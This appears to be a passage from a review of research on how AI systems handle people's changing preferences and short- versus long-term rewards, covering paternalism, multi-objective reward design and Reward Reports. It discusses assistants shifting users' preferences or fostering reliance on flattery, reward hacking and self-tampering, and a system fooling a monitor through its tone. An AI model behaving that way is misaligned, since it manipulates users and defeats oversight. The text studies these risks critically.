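The model doesn't specify which reward function should score which action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, which they call notions of alignment. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state, and to Derek, whose case they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

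| Notion | Whose judgement scores the actions | Turns Bob into a believer? | Turns Derek into a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, from three days | No |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
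| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how their judgement develops | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | No | No |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

Judging outcomes by what the person wanted at the start protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he started as a believer, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. Derek's case is stranger because the system satisfies his ambition by turning him into someone who no longer has it, then keeps him writing poems he hates.

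Real-time reward can favour an action that every version of a person likes less than the alternative, even though it seems fairer to let each version judge what happens to them. Suppose someone normally rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts them in a state where they rate everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and being influenced gets 20. They prefer being left alone in both states, yet the system earns 20 a day by influencing them and only 5 by leaving them alone.

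Arguably, this person really is better off, particularly if well-being is pleasant experience, but that assumes the two sets of ratings use the same scale. If natural Bob knew that a believer's ratings would outweigh his, he could rate conspiracies at −10,000, and the believer could exaggerate in return. A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, avoids this contest but would still keep showing conspiracies to a Bob who already believed them.

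Final reward, which uses the person's preferences at the end, is attractive because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. However, it lets the system change the preferences by which it is judged. Even over a single day, showing Bob conspiracies earns 100 by the preferences of the believer he becomes, while doing nothing earns 10 by his natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human ratings, because a rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

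The remaining approaches use a world without the system as a reference point. Natural shifts reward lets people grow in their own way, but without the system Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing how a person's judgement develops, which would rule out most teaching and therapy.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence if no version of the person objects. For every θ, it requires:

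expected total with the system, judged by R_θ ≥ expected total without it, judged by R_θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making another version worse off. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor towards either career. Such agreement is rare, and for Bob and Derek the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

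People would not always want the system to do nothing, either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. When tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule based only on them must treat the two cases alike, and a rule that protects Bob from conspiracies would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

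Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

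### Overruling what someone wants now

A designer who thinks Diana should get her nudge has to defend paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that they will be better off or protected from harm.

The simplest argument for paternalism, as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*, is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. What people want now may also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour, discusses adaptive preferences. People can stop wanting things they can't have without noticing that this is why. Someone who has given up on making friends may want nothing more than a soothing chatbot, and a system that provides one makes that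 preference less likely to change. The person's future self also has to live with the result and can't object yet. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to coerce them. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, partly because people know their own lives best. Dworkin points out that this creates only a presumption against interfering. The second is that choosing for oneself has value even when one chooses badly. This argument is harder to outweigh, but it still allows some restrictions that protect a person's later freedom, such as refusing to enforce a contract to become a slave.

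On this view, people may trade their own future for the present. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a government that could nudge someone to raise their monthly pension payment from £140 to £200. If the person pays less because they care much less about their retired self, the nudge corrects a mistake only if caring less is a mistake, which philosophers dispute. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that people don't have a stable set of "purified" preferences that would remain if their errors were removed. If so, designers who claim to serve what a user really wants may have nothing definite to discover.

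Opponents of paternalism can also use Elster's argument, because people's contentment after an intervention may be adaptive too. The designers who judge which wishes are defective may work for a company that profits from their judgement. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, many because they wanted to make their own decisions.

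A paternalist can reply, as Anderson and colleagues point out, that training on immediate approval already affects people's lives. Comforting people also doesn't always respect their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives doctors who hide the truth from their patients as an example of paternalism, and an assistant that hides its honest assessment to spare someone's feelings does much the same.

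There is some common ground. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Mill himself allowed stopping someone about to step onto a bridge they don't know is unsafe. By this standard, an assistant could correct a false belief or suggest waiting an hour before sending a furious message, but it couldn't overrule a calm and informed decision.

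### Approval after the fact

Defenders of nudging have tried to avoid the charge of paternalism by letting the affected person judge. A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any, and Sunstein (2024) holds that it should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". If this test is applied after the nudge, it resembles final reward, except that it relies on the judgement people would make with full information and no irrational biases.

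The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences creates a problem for this test. Such experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Pettigrew imagines that the government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But the government replaced this person's aims instead of helping to achieve them, and better information wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the parent isn't mistaken about anything.

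Asking people both before and after the change would block this nudge. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, Pettigrew's own test also uses the person's judgement at both times, but each judgement must give some weight to the values the person holds at other times. This allows some changes that the person's current values alone would reject. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing them at every decision could produce inconsistent plans, as with the agent that never gets round to working.

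### Reassurance now or a challenge

Suppose Maya has fallen out with her sister and asks a chat assistant every evening to confirm that she did nothing wrong. The assistant can reassure her, or it can ask how the quarrel looked to her sister. The table gives invented scores per evening.

| Who judges | Reassurance | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Maya on the first evening | 2 | −1 |
| Maya after a month of challenge | −2 | 3 |
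| Maya after a month of reassurance, if she regrets it | −2 | 3 |
| Maya after a month of reassurance, if she has come to rely on it | 4 | −2 |

Under initial reward, reassuring Maya for 30 evenings scores 60 points and challenging her scores −30. Under final reward, the scores depend on what reassurance does to her. If she would regret it, reassurance scores −60 and challenge scores 90. If she would come to rely on it, reassurance scores 120 and challenge scores 90, so the system has an incentive to make her reliant. This is a realistic worry, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial kept favouring the flattering model. ParetoUD would allow neither treatment if every version of Maya scored having no assistant at 0.

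Later approval is more convincing if it doesn't depend on which treatment the person received. A company could randomly assign consenting users like Maya to be reassured or challenged, then ask both groups a month later which they would rather have had. If the reassured group wished they had been challenged, being challenged couldn't have caused that wish. If each group preferred what it got, as Pettigrew's parents and childless people might, their approval wouldn't show which treatment was better. But the experiment would give only averages, and some users would differ from their group.

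Predicting each user's later view is riskier. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion by language models, warns that training on a poor estimate of what users would endorse on reflection could undermine the autonomy the training is meant to protect.

Even if every later Maya would prefer a challenge, the Maya of the first evening still objects. On a calm morning, she might agree in advance by telling the assistant to question her whenever she complains about her sister. But if she begs it to stop that evening, the designers face Alice's problem again, and always obeying the morning's instruction would amount to initial reward. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) note in *The citizen choice architect* that in many countries the law doesn't let people make binding agreements with their future selves, such as banning themselves from casinos. It would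 be odd to give a chat assistant the power to enforce such agreements.

A delay seems a better compromise. Maya could cancel the instruction at any time, but the change would take effect the next morning. Her earlier preference would still count until then, rather like in Pitis's historical discounting. The delay also fits Feinberg's view that it is acceptable to hold someone back temporarily to find out whether their choice is voluntary. It should not apply in a crisis, when she may need comfort immediately.

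The assistant has more room to challenge users when they have stated a goal than when they have only given instructions. If Maya says she wants to make up with her sister, challenging her may serve that goal, and the assistant can explain it that way. Pettigrew distinguishes this kind of paternalism, which overrides only people's choice of means, from the kind that overrides their aims. But goals can go out of date, and Derek's ambition was also a goal he had set himself. The assistant should therefore ask from time to time whether the user still has the goal, without arguing for an answer.

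### Limiting influence instead of choosing a judge

Some later work accepts that systems will influence people and tries to separate good influence from bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. It should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person at the end should endorse what happened. It must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. It also has an influence budget B:

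sum over time of (distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline) ≤ B

A second limit applies to the change at any single step, so the system can't use up the whole budget at once.

The limit on false beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which their reward numbers could not, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. It helps less with Maya. Kanwal and Tran apply the limit only to facts and not to moral disagreements, so the assistant couldn't falsely tell her that her sister never apologised, but it could tell her every night that she did nothing wrong. If she came to rely on the reassurance, she would endorse it at the end as well. The remaining safeguard is the influence budget, but its result could depend on whether the baseline is a Maya who talks to nobody or one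 who talks to a blunt friend.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that designers have to choose the baseline and the size of the budget, and that other limits could also be reasonable. A baseline without intervention can also protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination. Their paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments, so nobody knows yet whether a system could estimate these quantities well enough to stay within the limits.

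*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why better estimates wouldn't settle every case. When people change their minds because they have learned something, designers can defer to the better-informed view. But some changes in values involve no new information, so neither the earlier nor the later person is better informed. For such cases, Sharma and colleagues used a working rule when they classified real conversations with Claude. They counted a change as genuine moral learning if the user had reflected on the assistant's view and felt that the new position truly represented their values. This rule is sensible for reading transcripts, but Maya might also meet it if she had come to rely on reassurance.

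*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) therefore calls for more safeguards the more a system can shape preferences, including ways to reverse its influence and measures of well-being that don't depend on what users choose. For Maya, one such measure might be whether she and her sister are speaking again. Since that isn't the better outcome in every family, someone would have to decide whether it is in hers.

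## How the cases balance short-term and long-term aims

In Maya's case, as in the others, designers have to link a quick signal to a good that takes longer to appear.

| Case | Quick signal | Lasting good | Device that links them | Who set the weights | How researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and play | Reward from play | Reward from work | Weighted sum with changing weights | Whoever plans first, unless later planners get a say | Proof and toy examples |
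| Heart-rhythm drugs | Extra heartbeats | Survival | Proxy | Nobody; doctors assumed the link | Randomised trial that counted deaths |
| Sepsis (OVISS) | Organ-failure score, lactate, blood pressure, drug dose | Survival in hospital | Weighted sum | Researchers | Past records |
| Toothbrushing | Next brushing session | Brushing over 70 days | Penalty for frequent prompts | Experts, helped by simulations | Trial in which everyone had the penalty |
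| Driving | Progress and comfort | No crashes | Weighted sum, sometimes with a braking rule | Researchers, often by trial and error | Mostly simulation |
| Hiring | Hires from this round's interviews | Knowing which applicants succeed | Bonus for uncertainty | Researchers, by statistical convention | Old applications and simulation |
| Chat assistants | Users' ratings | Benefit after the chat | Weighted sum, or ratings after a simulated outcome | Companies and researchers | A/B tests and experiments with users |
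| MONA | Reward for this step | Success at the whole task | Overseer's approval | Researchers and the overseer | Three small simulated tasks |
| Changing wishes | What someone wants now | What is good for them over time | Choice of judge, or limits on influence | Unsettled | Invented examples |

Researchers, companies or experts set most of these weights, while the patients, passengers, applicants and users who live with the results set almost none. Of the checks in the table, only the drug trial randomly assigned people to treatments and then counted the final outcome directly.

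### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose three plans have short-term and long-term scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). An assistant that always comforts people might score (10, 0), and one that always challenges them might score (0, 10).

| Device | Rule | Plan it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w × S + (1 − w) × L | (10, 0) if w is above 0.5, (0, 10) if it is below |
| Constraint | Maximise S, subject to L ≥ 3 | (4, 4) |
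| Strict priority | Maximise L, and use S only to break ties | (0, 10) |
| Set of best trade-offs | List the plans that no other plan beats on one score without losing on the other, and let a person choose | Any of the three |

The middle plan never has the highest score, whatever the weight w. It always scores 4, while the two extreme plans score 10w and 10(1 − w). Those two scores add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5.

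*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same failure in Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine can collect low-value treasure quickly or travel further for more valuable treasure. A learner that tried 11 sets of weights still missed some of the best trade-offs. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall from an ideal score did much better but also missed some. In the example above, the ideal is (10, 10). The middle plan falls short by 6 on each score and each extreme plan falls short by 10 on one, so this rule picks the middle plan.

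Designers mostly use weighted sums. One reason, according to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that they can add up the rewards in advance and then use any standard learning algorithm. The weights are often a matter of judgement. *O-Researcher* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports, gives a weight of 0.6 to report quality and 0.2 each to tool use and formatting, and explains only that quality deserves more emphasis.

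A constraint protects one aim directly, but it ignores how narrowly a plan misses the floor. With a floor of 3 on the second score, a plan that scored (9.9, 2.9) would lose to one that scored (4, 4). Strict priority for the second score is more extreme, since (9, 9.9) would lose to (0, 10). A car that gave strict priority to avoiding crashes would stay parked, because any driving carries some risk of a crash.

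Constraints are also harder to learn. The Bellman equation relies on adding up rewards, and *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this no longer works with rules such as a minimum total. Suppose a treatment has two stages, and doctors want at least an 88% chance that the patient survives both. At each stage, a gentle option carries a 10% risk of death and a harsh option carries none. Using the gentle option once gives an acceptable 90% chance of survival, but using it twice gives 81%, which is too low.

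A system that applied the floor afresh at the second stage would calculate a 90% chance from that point on and choose the gentle option again. To avoid this, it has to track the risk it has already taken, much as Pitis's agent has to track its weights.

Letting a person choose avoids fixing the weights in advance, but somebody still has to decide which plans to list. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes two kinds of list. The Pareto front includes all three plans. The convex coverage set needs only enough plans to include a best one for every choice of weights, so here it contains just (10, 0) and (0, 10). A patient given only the shorter list would not see the middle plan.

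### When an average leaves people with all or nothing

If half the people get (10, 0) and the other half get (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), which beats the middle plan on both scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every best trade-off if a policy may choose at random like this. But each person still gets 10 on one score and 0 on the other.

A floor on the average doesn't prevent this. If 70% of people get (10, 0) and 30% get (0, 10), the average is (7, 3). That meets the floor of 3 and has a higher short-term score than the middle plan, so it ranks higher under the constraint, even though 70% of people get no long-term benefit.

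*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes valuing such a policy's average outcome from valuing each outcome separately and then averaging those values. Suppose people are only as well off as the lower of their two scores.

| Policy | Average outcome | Value of the average outcome | Average of each person's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the middle plan | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
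| Half get each extreme | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Hayes and Verstraeten (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, argue for the second way when someone's outcome depends on a single run of the policy. A sepsis patient has one course of treatment, so a good average across patients doesn't help one who got the wrong extreme. A chat assistant, by contrast, could comfort the same person one evening and challenge her the next, so she might end up with something like (5, 5) if the benefits add up.

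Designers can also apply a floor to every case instead of to the average. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes AI agents that produce spreadsheets and documents. Without a check on the file itself, a model could write plain text, give it the name of a Word document, and still earn partial credit. The researchers therefore used this rule:

reward = quality score if the file is valid, otherwise 0

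In their comparison, the training reward collapsed after step 40 without the check and improved steadily with it. The check works because a program can immediately test whether a file is valid, but there is no such test for whether a reply will leave a user better off in a year.

### Learning from long-term results that are partly missing

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, propose a method for choosing whom to treat when everyone's short-term result is known but some long-term results are missing. They start with a floor on one average and maximise the other, then rewrite the problem as a weighted sum:

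maximise average short-term result + λ × average long-term result

The best policy treats a person if:

short-term effect + λ × long-term effect ≥ 0

Suppose job training lowers someone's earnings by 2 at first and raises them by 3 later. The policy enrols this person if λ is at least two thirds.

Wu and colleagues treat the floor and the weighted sum as interchangeable. This is roughly right for averages over a large and varied population, because a policy can reach most intermediate trade-offs by treating slightly more or fewer people. The equivalence fails for a single choice among the three plans above, and it doesn't guarantee any individual a minimum.

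The method depends on two main assumptions:

- The records include everything that affected both who got the treatment and how they fared, and people of every kind had some chance of being treated and of going untreated.
- Among people with the same characteristics, treatment and short-term result, whether researchers recorded the long-term result has nothing to do with what that result was. Everyone also had some chance of being followed up.

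The second assumption can hold even when people with poor early results drop out more often, as they do in practice, but it fails if people drop out because of a later decline that nobody recorded.

In one respect, the method requires weaker assumptions than the surrogate index. It predicts missing outcomes separately for treated and untreated people, so it allows for treatments that affect the outcome in ways the short-term result doesn't capture. It could therefore have detected that the heart-rhythm drugs were toxic, but only if researchers had followed some of the patients who took them for long enough to count deaths.

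The researchers tested the method on data about job training, home visits to young children, and a short-video app. They simulated the long-term outcomes for all three, and the short-term outcomes for the first two. The table gives the results for job training, averaged over 50 runs with 10% of long-term outcomes missing.

| What the policy maximised | Short-term reward | Long-term reward | Balanced reward |
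|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term only | 1,698.0 | 1,147.3 | 2,845.4 |
| Long-term only | 1,605.8 | 1,260.4 | 2,866.2 |
| Both equally | 1,657.2 | 1,238.1 | 2,895.4 |

The balanced policy scored about 1% higher on the balanced reward than the long-term policy, and on the video data it led either alternative by about 0.2% or less. It should score highest on this reward, because that is what it maximised. The paper also argues that balancing is necessary because the balanced rewards are higher than the short-term or long-term ones, but in the job-training results the balanced reward is the sum of the other two, so it could hardly be lower than either.

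The simulated gaps in the data were also unlike real ones. The researchers hid the outcomes of the people whose short-term results and characteristics added up to the highest totals. These people had no chance of being followed up, which breaks the method's assumption. In practice, the people who drop out are usually those who do badly.

The method does not determine λ. The researchers weighted both aims equally, which is convenient for a comparison but doesn't show how much hardship now is worth accepting for a better job later.

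### Whether reward maximisers are act utilitarians

Adding up everyone's results and maximising the total is also what utilitarians recommend. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning system reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each action by how much pleasure it produces. Reward takes the place of pleasure, and the system tries to get as much of it as possible. On this view, several problems in AI safety are old objections to utilitarianism:

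- Utilitarians have trouble explaining why rights should hold when breaking them would do more good. Similarly, a system harms whatever its reward leaves out if doing so raises the total.
- Jeremy Bentham held that pushpin, a children's game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. By the same logic, reward from a loophole is as good as any other reward.
- Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, and thought that most people would refuse to spend their lives in it. A system that can tamper with its own reward signal has no such reason to refuse.

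The comparison with utilitarianism is inexact in places. A reward function can penalise broken promises or include fairness, so designers don't have to treat pleasure as the only good. Roff also describes people who jump a queue because they think their own time is more valuable, which leads to chaos when everybody does it. A utilitarian would count the delay to the others, but a learning system's reward includes such effects on others only if its designers add them, as the CIRCLES team did with the fuel burned by the cars behind.

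The maximising carries over. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss, and the same objection applies to the (5, 5) average.

Roff argues that a system with several aims needs a principled way to choose between them, and suggests either constraints or an extra value, such as fairness, that overrides the others when they conflict. But when two constraints conflict, the system still needs a way to choose between them. Constraints also work only if the system can't deceive whoever checks that it follows them. In the MONA loan experiment, the ordinary system satisfied the monitor while passing on nationality through its tone.

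Roff also proposes satiation, meaning that a system could have had enough reward, and expects this to be mathematically difficult. A simple version just caps each score before adding:

value = min(S, 4) + min(L, 4)

The middle plan then gets 8 and each extreme gets 4. If designers apply the cap to each person separately, splitting people evenly between the two extremes also averages only 4, so the middle plan still scores highest. Any cap below 8 leads to the same choice. The toothbrushing app has such a cap, since brushing beyond 180 seconds earns nothing extra. But someone has to decide how much is enough, and a cap set too low would stop a system from doing further good.

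### Who should decide the horizon

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that designers choose how far ahead a learning system plans, often without any precedent. In their example, a self-driving car that doesn't plan far enough ahead might brake hard just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and startles other drivers. A car that plans too far ahead might crawl along to save fuel or prepare for a junction miles away, and enrage the people behind it.

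A system with a longer horizon can also influence more of other people's behaviour. A company that plans traffic for a whole city makes decisions that normally belong to public authorities. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want regulators, standards bodies, courts and civil society to have a say. They compare the designer's future role to that of a civil engineer, whom authorities certify and the public trusts with important infrastructure.

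To make this possible, they propose Reward Reports, documents in which designers explain what a system optimises and update the explanation as the system changes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, set out a template. It asks for:

- the planning horizon, and why a learning system is better than a fixed rule
- the quantities in the reward, how the designers scaled them against each other, and how they decided on the scaling
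- quantities that the designers monitor but don't reward, and why they left them out
- known cases of reward hacking
- events that should trigger a review, and a log of every change

These questions would have been useful in several of the cases. SepsisAgent's designers would have had to explain why a 0.1 fall in lactate outweighs a one-point change in organ failure. OpenAI would have had to record how much weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update and what would make it reconsider that weight.

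There is little evidence that companies use Reward Reports. The published examples cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic project Flow. The researchers wrote the BlenderBot report themselves, in correspondence with the chatbot's designers. The project's website offers a template and invites contributions, and workshop participants have tried the method on real or imagined systems. None of these is an example of a company keeping a report up to date through several versions of a product, which is the purpose of the proposal.

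Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, concede that the reports fall short of tracking a system's performance over time. They also describe how documentation can become a formality. American agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects since 1970, but the assessments often served to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. China requires companies to file descriptions of their algorithms. Two scholars read part of the filing for Weibo's list of trending searches and found it so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

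The closest current equivalent may be OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, it explains what the company is trying to optimise for and how it balances its goals. But the document states intentions, and a reward function can differ from what its designers intended. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind Reward Reports, welcomes the Model Spec in the Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. He adds that contracts with suppliers often restrict the data on people's preferences, and that publishing reward models would carry more risk for a company than benefit, because few researchers are able to study them.

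A report would show who chose the horizon, but not who should choose it. That probably differs between cases. A chat assistant's user can choose between comfort and challenge, because the result mostly affects that user. Pedestrians can't opt out of a car's reward function, so a public authority has a stronger claim to set its limits. An unconscious sepsis patient can't choose either, but people who have survived sepsis could help set the reward weights.

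### Three studies that would help

To set weights across time scales, researchers could ask sepsis survivors and their relatives to choose between pairs and triples of outcomes, such as a slightly better chance of survival against a lower risk of lasting disability. Some choices should include a middle option like (4, 4). If people prefer it to both extremes, no weighted sum of those scores can represent their preferences, and the reward would need a floor or a cap. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether their answers are stable. The researchers could then use the same hospital records to train one policy on these preferences and another on the designers' weights. If the two policies rarely recommended different doses, the exact weights would matter little.

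Most tests of a proxy measure it once, before anyone trains a system to raise it. To test whether user ratings remain a good proxy for well-being under optimisation, a company could build four versions of a chat assistant, one not optimised for ratings and the others optimised lightly, moderately and heavily on the same ratings. It would randomly assign about 1,600 users to each version and survey their well-being after three months. Ratings should rise with each level of optimisation. If well-being rose at first and then fell, the company would know roughly how hard it could optimise for ratings. The result would apply only to that proxy and that kind of model, since a more capable model might find new ways to please people without helping them.

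When a result arrives after hundreds of decisions, researchers need to know which decisions caused it. A toothbrushing trial could randomly assign people to frequent or rare prompts for ten weeks, randomly assign them again for the next ten, and examine the teeth of the four resulting groups a year or two later. Comparing two groups that differed only in their first period would measure the lasting effect of the early prompts. Researchers could then give a learning method the records of half the participants and check whether its estimates match the effects measured in the other half. A sepsis trial could use the same design by randomly assigning patients again after the first day and counting survival at 90 days, though it would need far more patients than VASSPR to separate the effects of the two decisions.
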